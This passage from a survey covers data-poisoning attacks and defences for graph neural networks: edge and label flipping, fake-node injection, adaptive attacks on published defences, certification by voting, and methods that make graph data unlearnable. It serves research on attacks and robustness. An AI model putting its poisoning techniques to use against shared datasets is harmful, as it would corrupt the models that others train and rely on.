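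These effects are much smaller than those of unlearnable images, but a poisoner who makes unlearnable images alters every example. Even a 5% budget on Cora-ML lets the poisoner change 399 edges, which is more than one for each of the 281 labelled nodes.

With 5% of the edges changed, both GNNs did worse on Citeseer than a simple classifier that ignored the edges. A trainer who noticed this could train without the edges, which limits the damage from an edge attack to roughly the benefit the edges had provided.

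The search, which picks one change at a time, is probably far from optimal. When Zügner and Günnemann let it change Citeseer's features as well as its edges, with the same total budget of 10%, the error rate was 37.2%, compared with 38.6% for changing edges alone. Having more options can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the search seems to miss better combinations of changes, although the difference is small.

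Knowledge of the whole graph mattered more. In another test, the attacker saw only a connected part of the graph with 30% of the nodes. A GCN's error rate rose to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but on Citeseer it was 28.7%, almost the same as on the clean graph.

Another experiment separated harm in training from harm at prediction. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges, then swapped the trained weights between the clean and altered graphs. Weights trained on the clean graph were 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. Weights trained on the altered graph were only 52% accurate on the clean one. Nearly all the harm from this attack therefore came through training. Zügner and Günnemann tested the weights on nodes that their poisoner could see, so this result is consistent with the small inductive losses that Erdogan and colleagues measured.

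All these figures are for features based on simple word counts. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) found in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* that GNNs lose less accuracy when a language model computes the features.

### Why the changes join unlike nodes near the labelled ones

About 80% of the changes that the meta-gradient attack made to Cora-ML added edges, mostly between papers on different topics. Both tendencies can be explained by how a GCN averages over neighbours. Citation graphs are homophilous, meaning that linked nodes usually share a class, so averaging improves accuracy. An edge to a dissimilar node makes the average misleading.

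But joining unlike nodes isn't enough. DICE does this deliberately, using the true label of every node, and it raised errors on Cora-ML by only 1.4 points. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, showed that the position of the new edges matters as well. On a version of Cora where 10% of the nodes had training labels, they ran the meta-gradient attack with a 5% budget and counted where the changes fell:

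- 13 were between two training nodes.
- 238 were between a training node and a test node.
- 2 were between two test nodes.

*Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) had already reported this clustering. When the attack changed 20% of all edges, it made more changes among the training nodes than there had been edges between them.

Li and colleagues explain it as a mismatch between training and test data. For each class $c$, they compare the neighbourhood averages $\tilde{x}$ of training nodes with those of test nodes:

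$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x \mid c),\; p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x \mid c)\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $|C|$ is the number of classes. In the averaging example, suppose the poisoner adds three unlike neighbours to every labelled node of the positive class. The model then learns that an average of −0.2 means "positive", which is wrong for test nodes that still average +1. If the poisoner did the same to the test nodes, they would average −0.2 too, and the model would classify them correctly. DICE spreads its changes over the whole graph, including the test nodes, which partly cancels the effect of the attack.

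Changing a fixed number of edges also shifts a small group of nodes further than a large one. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised graph with two classes and the same number of edges at every node. Their experiments on Cora fit the prediction. With 10% of the edges changed, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 71.6% when 10% of the nodes had training labels, but only from 87.2% to 83.1% when 50% did. When 90% of the nodes had labels, the changes clustered around the few test nodes instead, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 79.4%. In that case, most of the harm probably happens when the model makes predictions.

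Li and colleagues ran a more direct test in which information could flow only one way along the added edges between training and test nodes. The attack did more damage than the ordinary version when only the training nodes received information, and was much weaker when only the test nodes did. Like the weight-swapping experiment, this indicates that the harm comes mainly through training when few nodes have labels.

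### Larger graphs

The meta-gradient attack scores every pair of nodes each time it changes an edge, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at about 20,000 nodes. Storing 4 bytes per pair alone takes 1.56 GB for PubMed (19,717 papers), 115 GB for arXiv (169,343 papers) and 24 TB for Products (about 2.4 million items).

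Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoided storing the full matrix of node pairs. Their method, PR-BCD, draws a random block of node pairs and gives each pair a probability of being flipped, starting at zero. It computes gradients only for the pairs in the block and adjusts their probabilities, scaling them back whenever the expected number of flips exceeds the budget. It then replaces pairs whose probability is still zero with new random ones and keeps the rest. After many rounds, it draws the actual flips from the final probabilities. The extra memory depends on the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. On the arXiv dataset, training a GNN and attacking it together took less than two minutes on a GPU with 11 GB of memory.

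The method skips most of the possible edges on a large graph, but this seems to make little difference. On small graphs, it did about as well as methods that check every pair of nodes, probably because many different edge changes do similar damage.

Geisler and colleagues also found that attacks using the usual cross-entropy loss waste much of their budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Lowering the probability of such a node's correct class from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the loss by 2.3 without adding an error. With two classes, lowering the correct-class probability of a correctly classified node from 0.55 to 0.45 adds an error but raises the loss by only 0.2. An attack that maximises the average loss will therefore often choose the misclassified node. When they counted only correctly classified nodes in the loss, a simple gradient attack on PubMed reduced accuracy by twice as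 much.

On Products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores edges. These attacks left the trained weights fixed, so they show harm only at prediction time. Erdogan and colleagues later adapted PR-BCD to poisoning and, with a 5% budget on PubMed, reduced a GCN's accuracy from 78% to 12%. PubMed has three classes, so 12% is well below chance, as also happens with error-maximising noise on images. The setting was very favourable to the poisoner, because only 60 nodes had labels and the budget allowed more than 30 changed edges per labelled node.

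### Flipping labels

A poisoner who can't change edges may be able to change some of the training labels. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, studied this for label propagation, an older method that has no neural network. It builds a graph by joining examples with similar features, giving more similar pairs a stronger edge. It then keeps the known labels fixed at +1 or −1 and chooses the other scores $\hat y$ so that strongly joined examples get similar ones:

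$$\min_{\hat y}\; \frac12 \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,(\hat y_i - \hat y_j)^2$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between examples $i$ and $j$. The solution has the form $\hat y_u = K y_l$, where $y_l$ holds the known labels and the matrix $K$ depends only on the graph. Each prediction is therefore a weighted average of the known labels. Suppose the weights for one example are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the corresponding labels are +1, +1 and −1. Its score is 0.6. Flipping the first label changes the score to −0.4, so the predicted class is wrong. The same flip can change the prediction for every other example that depends mostly on that label.

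Finding the best set of labels to flip is difficult because there are about 2.1 million ways to flip five labels out of 50, and the number grows very quickly with more labels. A greedy search flips whichever label causes the most new errors and then repeats, but it can miss labels that do damage only in combination. Liu and colleagues instead gave every label a probability of being flipped, adjusted all the probabilities together by gradient descent, and flipped the labels with the highest probabilities. They report that this worked much better than the greedy search.

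Their most striking result used 50,000 images of handwritten digits from two classes, 50 of them labeled. Flipping two labels raised the error rate to about 50%, no better than guessing. An ordinary image classifier would lose little accuracy with 4% of its labels wrong, but here every prediction depends on the same 50 labels. The result doesn't carry over directly to GNNs, which also learn from features and could partly compensate for a wrong label. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020) continued this work with a label attack that doesn't require knowing the examples' features.

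### Adding fake nodes

Attackers often cannot change the edges between existing nodes. To change who is friends with whom on a social network, they would have to break into users' accounts or the company's database. Creating fake accounts is much easier. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents NIPA, a poisoning attack based on this approach. The attacker adds nodes with chosen features, labels and edges, and leaves the edges between real nodes unchanged. The budget limits the number of new edges.

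As before, three fake neighbours with the value −1 outweigh a node's own value and one neighbour of the same class. The fake labels also do harm during training, because a fake node labelled "positive" and surrounded by negative nodes trains the model to associate negative neighbourhoods with the positive class.

NIPA uses reinforcement learning to build the attack one edge at a time. At each step, it picks a fake node, then another node to join it to, then a label for the fake node. Its reward depends on how many nodes a surrogate model misclassifies. Making the three choices in sequence keeps the search manageable. With 28 fake papers in Cora-ML, NIPA compares 2,873 options per step instead of about 556,000 combinations of fake node, neighbour and label.

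Sun and colleagues report that NIPA reduced overall accuracy more than earlier attacks did on several graphs. However, it makes the strong assumption that the trainer will accept the fake nodes' labels as training data. This is plausible where users describe themselves, for example by listing their interests. A trainer who labels nodes by hand would avoid the fake labels, but the fake edges would remain. The attack also requires real users to accept friend requests from the fake accounts.

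Many later injection attacks act only at prediction, so they are not availability attacks in the sense of altering training data:

- *Cluster Attack* (2021) queries a trained model and adds fake nodes that make it misclassify chosen victims, with as little effect on other nodes as possible.
- *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) also attacks trained models. It leaves NIPA out of its comparisons, partly because NIPA poisons training in a transductive setting.
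- *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) joins each fake node to a chosen target. The earlier methods it reviews, including TDGIA and G²A²C, attack at prediction too.

The difference disappears if the trainer later retrains on a graph that still contains the fake nodes. Nobody designed these attacks to survive retraining, but some might. Geisler and colleagues tested this by changing edges instead of adding fake nodes. They attacked one node at a time on Cora-ML, changing at most half as many edges as the node already had. The attack succeeded against 65% of the nodes while the GCN's weights stayed fixed, and 79% after retraining on the altered graph.

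## How graph attacks fare against defences and stricter tests

The accuracy losses in the previous section were mostly measured on models trained without precautions. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences for GNNs, usually against changed edges, and reported that they restore much of the lost accuracy. Most of those gains have since disappeared under stricter tests, and some of the attacks on labels have also turned out to be weaker.

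### What the defences exploit

Edge attacks mostly join unlike nodes, so before training, Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge whose nodes share too few features. For papers represented by the words they use, the Jaccard similarity is the number of words that both papers use divided by the number that at least one of them uses. If two papers use 20 words each and share two of them, their similarity is 2/38, or about 0.05.

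SVD-GCN replaces the matrix of edges with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the $r$ strongest patterns in it:

$$A \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term is a pattern of connections across the graph, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. A large group of papers that cite one another shows up in the strong patterns. A single stray edge hardly affects those patterns, so it mostly disappears. The designers had noticed that Nettack, the 2018 attack on single nodes, mainly changed the weak patterns.

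ProGNN learns a cleaned graph during training. It alternates between updating the GNN's weights and the weight of each edge. The loss for the edge weights includes the usual classification loss and the distance from the original graph. Three further terms favour a graph with few edges, low rank and similar features at both ends of each edge.

Other defences change how the GNN combines neighbours. GNNGuard filters out edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average with something close to a median, which a few extreme neighbours can't move far. For example, the values 1, 1, 1 and −10 have an average of −1.75 but a median of 1.

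### Attacks designed against each defence

A poisoner who knows which property a defence checks can avoid the edges it would catch. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. Even if a similarity filter ruled out 99% of them, nearly 40,000 would remain, and a 5% budget allows only 399 changes. Many of the remaining pairs would join papers on the same topic, but the poisoner needs only a few hundred that don't.

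Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences by how they work and found that almost none had faced an attack of this kind. The usual test was to alter a graph to attack an ordinary GCN, then give that graph to the defended model. To avoid picking easy targets, the team chose seven popular defences before running any experiments, then designed attacks against each. The seven were the five above plus RGCN, which represents nodes by probability distributions, and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features. The attacker knew everything about the model, including its defence.

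Most of the work went into getting a useful gradient. SVD-GCN's approximation step makes gradients unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it while computing the attack:

$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W(A)$$

LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ holds the changed edges, and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The weights $W(A)$ estimate how well each change fits the strong patterns, and so how well it would survive the approximation. The attack did particularly well by adding edges to nodes that already had many. The final test used the original defence with its approximation step intact.

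Attacking ProGNN took more trial and error. At first, attacks worked only if the trainer used the same random seed as the attacker, so the researchers computed the changes on several models trained with different seeds. They developed a first working attack in about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and in three days for SVD-GCN.

They also improved the meta-gradient attack. Like PR-BCD, their Meta-PGD adjusts flip probabilities for many pairs of nodes together. It was often stronger than the original, which supports the suspicion that choosing flips one at a time misses better combinations.

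Mujkanovic and colleagues compared defences across budgets by plotting accuracy against the share of edges changed. For attacks on the whole test set, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges. They measured only up to the point where the two met, since beyond it the trainer would do better to discard the edges.

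By this measure and a similar one for attacks on single nodes, the adaptive attacks lowered the defences' apparent robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than a well-tuned GCN with no defence, and most of the others made little difference. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% with only 2% of the edges changed. GRAND and the median-based defence kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported.

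These averages cover both poisoning and attacks made after training, and they describe a worst case. A real poisoner has to alter the graph before the trainer chooses a defence, and may guess the wrong one. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tried each altered graph on the other models, the attack designed for a given model was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases, but many defences were also vulnerable to changes computed for another model, particularly ProGNN. The researchers published the altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. Passing it doesn't prove much, because SVD-GCN would have passed part of it before anyone designed an attack for it.

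### A purifier that learns from other graphs

ProGAP, which Xue and colleagues published in August 2026, trains a detector to recognise edges that an attacker has added. The researchers train it on one large graph, where they insert edges with a standard gradient attack, so they know which ones are false. The detector scores each edge by combining a GCN's output with the similarity of the two nodes' features.

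To use the detector on a new graph, the trainer learns two small vectors, called prompts, and leaves the detector's weights unchanged. It adds one prompt to the features of nodes in areas where many nodes have few edges, and the other to the features of nodes in areas where many nodes don't resemble their neighbours. ProGAP then deletes the edges with low scores. An MLP also supplies labels for some unlabelled nodes, because its predictions don't depend on edges that may be false.

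Xue and colleagues report that, under non-adaptive attacks, ProGAP beat eight other defences in 78% of the scenarios they evaluated, with gains of 1% to 9%. They also report that it cut running time on PubMed from 22.85 to 10.11 seconds. They separately considered an attacker who knows the detector, the prompts and the classifier, a kind of test that the older defences had lacked.

ProGAP can delete edges but can't restore missing ones. This may matter against an adaptive attacker, since Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the median-based defence.

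### Features from language models

Better node features may protect a GNN even without a dedicated defence. In March 2026, Ma and colleagues built 24 models by combining eight ways of computing features from text with three kinds of GNN. Some methods used a large language model to turn the text directly into a vector. Others asked one to explain the text first, or fine-tuned a smaller language model. The baseline used older, simpler text features.

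The tests used two citation graphs (Cora and PubMed), a graph of products, and Tape-arxiv23, a collection of papers released after many of the language models. Tape-arxiv23 was included to check whether the models did well only because they had seen the answers during pretraining. Six attacks changed edges, three of them aimed at single nodes and three at overall accuracy. Another three changed characters, words or sentences in the nodes' text.

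The models with language-model features were more accurate than the baseline under attack and lost a smaller share of their clean accuracy. The difference was greatest when the attacker made many changes. Ma and colleagues found no consistent link between this advantage and possible leaks of the answers. They think the features help by carrying more information about a node's class and its place in the graph. If a paper's own text already makes its topic clear, a few misleading neighbours should matter less.

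The attacker in this study saw the graph, the text and some labels but didn't know which language model or GNN the trainer would use, so the attacks weren't adaptive. An attack computed on a surrogate with similar features would be a harder test, and open language models make it feasible. Ma and colleagues found that changing edges and text together did more damage than changing either alone.

In some cases, using the new features to delete suspicious edges raised accuracy above its level on the clean graph. The deletions probably do more than undo the attack, since real citation graphs also contain links between topics, and removing some of those can help a GCN too.

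### Correcting the tests of label poisoning

Weak testing had made edge defences look too strong, and it made attacks on labels look too strong as well. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, found six problems in earlier evaluations, most of which came from assuming an unrealistically careless trainer:

- The validation set, which the trainer uses to choose settings, was much larger than the training set. On Cora-ML it had 500 labelled nodes, compared with 140 for training. A real trainer would train on the larger set.
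- The validation labels were always clean. A trainer who had clean labels could simply use them and ignore the poisoned ones.
- Each class had the same number of training labels, although real classes differ in size.
- The trainer kept the default settings, which other researchers had tuned for clean data.
- The papers didn't report how much results varied between random splits of the data.
- The attacks faced only undefended models.

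One correction, poisoning the validation labels as well, made all the attacks stronger. But random splits reduced the effect of the optimised attacks by up to 17 percentage points, and trying just 20 combinations of settings also recovered much of the accuracy. With 5% or 15% of labels flipped, a 2022 attack whose paper claimed the best results did no better than random flips once the trainer tuned the model. LafAK, the strongest earlier attack, lost an average of about 9 points of its effect across models on Cora-ML. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, a 2023 workshop paper by the same researchers, had found differences of up to 19.37% on that dataset.

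Lingam and colleagues found that GNNs were still vulnerable. When they tried every possible single flip on a very small version of Cora-ML, the worst one lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.27% to 64.36%. They then designed stronger attacks for larger graphs.

One group of attacks uses a linear surrogate, whose trained weights follow from a formula. Its scores for the test nodes are $\hat Y_u = KH$, as in label propagation. $H$ holds the training labels, and $K$ depends only on the graph and the features. One possible goal is to minimise the total score that test nodes give to their correct classes. This total splits into one term per training node:

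$$\sum_{u} \hat Y_{u,\,y_u} = \sum_i W_{i,\,h_i}, \qquad W_{i,c} = \sum_{u:\,y_u=c} K_{ui}$$

Here $y_u$ is the correct class of test node $u$, and $h_i$ is the label the poisoner gives to training node $i$. Suppose one training paper contributes 6 to the total under its true topic, 2 under a second topic and −1 under a third. Changing its label to the third topic lowers the total by 7. If the best change to another paper's label lowers the total by only 3, the first paper is the better target. The poisoner can rank the papers by how much their best label change lowers the total, then flip labels in that order until the budget runs out, without searching through combinations.

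The poisoner may use flips on nodes that the model already gets wrong, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean many errors. The main experiments also let the poisoner see the test nodes' true labels, as a worst case. The new attacks were still up to about 8 points stronger than the best earlier one under the corrected tests.

Attacks that flipped labels only between two classes often did better than attacks that could use any class. Suppose two topics account for 40 of 100 training labels. Flipping 20 labels between them makes half of the 40 wrong, so the model can no longer distinguish the two topics. If the attacker instead spreads 20 flips evenly over seven topics, about 80% of each topic's labels stay correct, and the model can still learn the topics. Lingam and colleagues prove that random flips between two classes lower accuracy more than random flips among all classes.

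### Defending against flipped labels

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) tested a defence called CoLAT against two of these attacks. The NTK attack flips labels between two classes, while SMulti can use any class. CoLAT trains a second GNN to give linked nodes similar vectors if their labels agree and dissimilar ones if they don't. It treats labelled nodes that fit badly with their neighbours as suspicious. In every round of training, CoLAT changes the labels of the most suspicious nodes to the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability, then trains the classifier on the result.

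The table shows accuracy (%) on clean test labels for an ordinary GCN and for one trained with CoLAT.

| Dataset and attack | GCN, 10% flipped | CoLAT, 10% flipped | GCN, 30% flipped | CoLAT, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, NTK | 64.7 | 77.7 | 46.3 | 53.4 |
| Cora-ML, SMulti | 66.7 | 78.8 | 35.6 | 67.4 |
| Citeseer, NTK | 67.2 | 72.9 | 33.2 | 42.9 |
| Citeseer, SMulti | 67.4 | 71.4 | 41.0 | 59.4 |
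| PubMed, NTK | 69.4 | 77.1 | 35.2 | 76.4 |
| PubMed, SMulti | 74.3 | 78.4 | 49.9 | 71.1 |

On clean labels, the ordinary GCN scored 82.7% on Cora-ML, 74.1% on Citeseer and 79.4% on PubMed, and CoLAT did slightly better on all three.

Most of this improvement can't come from correcting the labels. In one run on Cora-ML, the attack flipped 28 labels. CoLAT restored 10 of them but also changed 13 clean labels, leaving 31 wrong labels in the training data. Accuracy still rose by 12%, probably because CoLAT's errors change from round to round and don't follow the poisoner's pattern, so the model can't learn them as consistently. Using the same detector once, to change suspicious labels before training, gave much smaller gains.

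CoLAT depends on linked nodes sharing a class. On Actor, a graph where they often don't, it raised accuracy only from 20.0% to 24.4% when SMulti flipped 10% of the labels. Bissessur and colleagues also tested it only against existing attacks, none designed against CoLAT. A poisoner who knew about the detector could try flipping the labels of linked nodes in groups, so that the wrong labels agree. Until someone tests an attack like that, CoLAT's results deserve the same caution as the early results for edge defences.

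A trainer may also discover the poison only after training. In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025) repaired GNNs after finding as little as 5% of the altered data. Their method makes the model unlearn the known bad labels or edges and separates affected neighbours from them. It recovered most of the accuracy of a model trained on fully corrected data. Retraining without the known 5% worked less well, because the other 95% was still in the training data. The attacks in these tests confused two chosen classes, so the results are weaker evidence about damage spread over a whole graph.

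### Certificates for a shared graph

No adaptive attack can break a valid certificate within its stated budget. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a graph counterpart of the voting method used for language models, in which the models vote on the class of each node. As with language models, the guarantee requires the winner's lead to be more than twice the number of changes, or exactly twice if the winner would also win a tie. Even if all the models agree, the guarantee covers at most half as many changes as there are models.

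Image datasets are easy to divide among models because each example goes to just one. The nodes of a graph depend on one another, but the proof only requires that each label or edge the poisoner can change reaches just one model. Gosch and colleagues therefore use a fixed calculation to assign each label based on its node's features, and each edge based on the features of both its nodes. They assume that the features are clean. If the assignment depended on the edges instead, one false edge could move many others to different models and the guarantee would fail.

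Each model can use the whole graph when only labels are at risk, but gets only its own share of the edges when those are at risk.

The greater difficulty is that graphs have too little data to divide among many models. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled images, an earlier version of the method used 1,000 models and certified 50% accuracy against 392 flipped labels. In Gosch and colleagues' experiments, Cora-ML has only 843 training labels, so each of 80 models gets about ten from which to learn seven topics. Their combined accuracy is about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN. Dividing the edges among 50 models gives each model about 160 edges for 2,810 papers, which leaves most papers isolated. With more than about 30 models, accuracy falls below that of an MLP, which no change to the edges can affect.

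Gosch and colleagues solve this by having each model create extra training data from its own share. To add labels, a model first spreads the known ones along the edges, then trains a GNN and adds that network's most confident predictions. To add edges, it trains a GNN and links nodes that the network confidently places in the same class. The models exchange nothing, so each original label or edge still affects only one of them. Accuracy on clean data typically recovers to 70–80%.

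The number of models sets an upper limit on what the certificates can cover:

| Data at risk | Models | Most changes covered | Share of the labels or edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML labels | 80 | 40 | 4.7% |
| PubMed labels | 500 | 250 | 4.2% |
| Cora-ML edges | 800 | 400 | 5.0% |
| PubMed edges | 800 | 400 | 0.9% |

Few nodes come close to these limits, because reaching them requires every model to agree. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, the method certified correct predictions for 66.5% of test nodes against changes to 5% of the labels, and for 36.2% against changes to 10%. LabelCert, an exact method for infinitely wide networks that works only with very few labels, certified 68.7% and 32.6%. The guarantees at 10% are too weak to be useful, because a model that always predicted the larger class would be right at least half the time, and poisoning couldn't change its answer.

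On some graphs, edges add little accuracy for a certificate to protect. An ordinary GCN beat the MLP, which ignores edges, by 4.8 points on Cora-ML and 10.6 on PubMed, but did worse on Citeseer. Certifying predictions against changes to both labels and edges is harder still. On the smaller graphs, which allowed only about ten models, hardly any predictions were certified as safe against even one change. The method's extra labels and edges also rely on linked nodes sharing a class. On artificial graphs, the method began to help when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

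A certificate gives only a lower bound, so the voting models may withstand more than it guarantees. Gosch and colleagues tested edge changes that Meta-PGD had computed for an ordinary GCN, and these hardly affected a vote of 800 models. But that attack wasn't adaptive, and nobody has yet worked out how to compute one that accounts for both the division of the data and the vote.

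## Making graph data unlearnable

An owner who wants to make graph data unlearnable plants patterns that make it easy to fit, so that a model will learn those patterns and little else, then fail on clean graphs that lack them. An attacker who alters a shared graph also wants the trained model to do badly, but doesn't care whether the altered graph is hard to fit.

Most of this work concerns graph classification, where the dataset is a collection of small labeled graphs. MUTAG, for example, contains 188 molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and the task is to predict whether a molecule causes genetic mutations. As with images, changing one example doesn't affect the others. The test graphs are also separate and clean, so any harm has to come through training. But edges and atom types are discrete, so the owner can't make tiny changes to them as with pixels.

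### Error-minimising structural poisoning

*Unlearnable Graph* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted Huang and colleagues' error-minimising method to edges. Its method, error-minimising structural poisoning (EMinS), alternates between training a surrogate GNN on the altered graphs and flipping edges to lower the surrogate's loss.

The owner scores every pair of nodes by a gradient, as in the meta-gradient attack, but looks for flips that lower the loss instead of raising it. A missing edge with a gradient of −0.4 is therefore worth adding, and an existing edge with a gradient of 0.3 is worth removing. The method makes the most promising flips first and stops when it reaches the budget or when no remaining flip looks helpful.

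The owner keeps the surrogate's weights fixed while choosing the flips. The same shortcut made Zügner and Günnemann's attack nearly useless, but it suits this method better because the immediate goal is a low training loss under the current weights.

In 2023, Liu, Fan and colleagues reported that changing at most 5% of potential edges cut accuracy on COLLAB from 77.33% to 42.47%. COLLAB contains 5,000 collaboration networks of researchers, in three classes. The 5% is a share of all the places where an edge could be, not just the existing edges. An average COLLAB graph has about 74 nodes and 2,400 edges, so the limit is nearly 280 edges added or removed. A second limit, tied to the number of existing edges, may have lowered that.

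Liu, Fan and colleagues acknowledged in their poster on the method that people could see the changes to sparse graphs such as MUTAG. They also assumed that the owner knew which kind of network the trainer would use.

The COLLAB result looks weaker in a longer preprint from October 2023, *GraphCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues), which tested EMinS again with four kinds of GNN. The largest drop on COLLAB was for GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features. EMinS lowered its accuracy from 77.83% to 63.00%, but random flips lowered it to 65.73%. For two of the other networks, random flips did slightly more damage than optimised ones. The preprint doesn't explain the difference from the earlier result. One possible reason is that the researchers, short of computing power, ran 500 optimisation steps instead of 5,000 on the larger datasets.

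### Features and planted subgraphs

GraphCloak adds two alternatives to EMinS. For a graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ edges, its budget is

$$c = \left\lfloor \min\left(\frac{E}{10},\; 0.05\,V^2\right) \right\rfloor$$

A molecule with 18 nodes and 20 edges has $E/10 = 2$ and $0.05 \times 18^2 = 16.2$, so the owner may make two changes. On sparse graphs like this one, the number of edges sets the limit.

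The feature version, EMinF, changes node categories, such as atom types, but not edges. It also trains a surrogate model and searches for changes that lower the loss.

The subgraph version, SubInj, is the graph equivalent of a label hint in text and doesn't need a surrogate. The owner generates one random pattern of five nodes for each class, including each of the ten possible edges with probability 0.6. In every graph of that class, the owner then picks five random nodes and replaces their features and the edges among them with those of the pattern.

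The table shows a GCN's accuracy (%) on clean test graphs in the 2023 experiments. IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI contain networks of people who worked on films together.

| Dataset | Clean training data | Random edge flips | EMinS (edges) | EMinF (features) | SubInj (subgraphs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 83.3 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 36.0 |
| PROTEINS | 71.5 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 41.0 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 78.3 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
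| IMDB-MULTI | 57.4 | 54.3 | 51.2 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| COLLAB | 84.7 | 79.2 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 61.6 |

On a sixth dataset, ENZYMES, the GCN had little accuracy to lose because it scored only 22.5% with clean training data. Random guessing among the six classes would give about 17%.

The planted subgraphs reduced accuracy the most on every dataset in the table. The comparison is unfair on small graphs, though, because overwriting five of a molecule's 18 atoms can involve up to 15 changes (ten pairs of nodes and five atom types), while the other two methods may make only two. The effect also depends on the network. On MUTAG, SubInj reduced GraphSAGE's accuracy only from 79.8% to 73.7%, but it reduced the GCN's to 36.0%. About a third of MUTAG's molecules belong to the smaller class, so the GCN had probably learned to put nearly every molecule without a planted pattern in that class.

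SubInj also doesn't require the owner to know anything about the trainer's network or training routine. EMinS and EMinF assume that the owner knows both, and they can lose much of their effect when this is wrong. Liu, Fan and colleagues tested this with a GIN, a network that adds up the neighbours' features instead of averaging them. On IMDB-BINARY, changes computed on a GIN lowered its accuracy from 73.5% to about 66%. Changes computed on a GCN lowered it only to 69.5% for edges and 69.2% for features, slightly less than random edge flips, which lowered it to 68.0%. On IMDB-MULTI, the mismatched changes beat random flips by two or three points, but SubInj beat them by more than ten.

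Adding clean graphs to the training data sharply weakened EMinS and EMinF, as happens with unlearnable images. SubInj was less affected. When the owner altered 80% of the graphs in IMDB-BINARY, the GCN's accuracy was 63.2%, close to the 61.8% it reached when all of them were altered.

The tests of countermeasures are less reassuring for a data owner than Liu, Fan and colleagues suggest. They conclude that adversarial training only slightly reduces the protection for a GIN, but on MUTAG it raised the GIN's accuracy under SubInj from 36.0% to 65.8%, recovering more than half of the accuracy lost to the attack. For GraphSAGE, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 34.2% even on clean data. The training had evidently failed, so this result doesn't show whether the protection would survive adversarial training that worked.

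GraphCloak also ran seven anomaly detectors on the altered IMDB-BINARY graphs, and most found nothing unusual. But these detectors look for outliers, and a pattern in every graph of a class isn't an outlier. A trainer could search for small subgraphs that occur in nearly all the graphs of one class and none of the others, much like counting words in text to find a label hint. GraphCloak doesn't include such a test. The patterns are also less well hidden in small graphs, since SubInj increased the average number of edges in MUTAG by about 15%.

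### One release for several tasks

An owner often can't predict what a trainer will do with a graph. The trainer might classify whole graphs or single nodes, or predict which pairs of nodes share an edge (link prediction). EMinS and GraphCloak are designed for graph classification with one set of labels.

*MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026), a preprint from September, aims to cover all three tasks with one altered dataset. The method changes only node features and keeps every edge and label. It trains one surrogate encoder for all the tasks, with a separate output layer for each. It alternates between training the surrogate and changing the features, for 180 to 280 rounds depending on the dataset.

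The owner may change each value of a numerical feature by up to 0.2 standard deviations of that feature, using gradient steps like those for pixels. For categorical features such as atom types, MUGEN uses GraphCloak's budget, which allows changes to two atoms in a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds.

The main difference from earlier methods is the loss that the feature changes have to lower. A low prediction loss doesn't guarantee that the planted patterns for different classes are far apart. MUGEN therefore measures the separation directly, with a formula first used to make unlearnable images work across training methods:

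$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSD}} = \frac{1}{C(C-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \frac{s_c + s_{c'} + \epsilon}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

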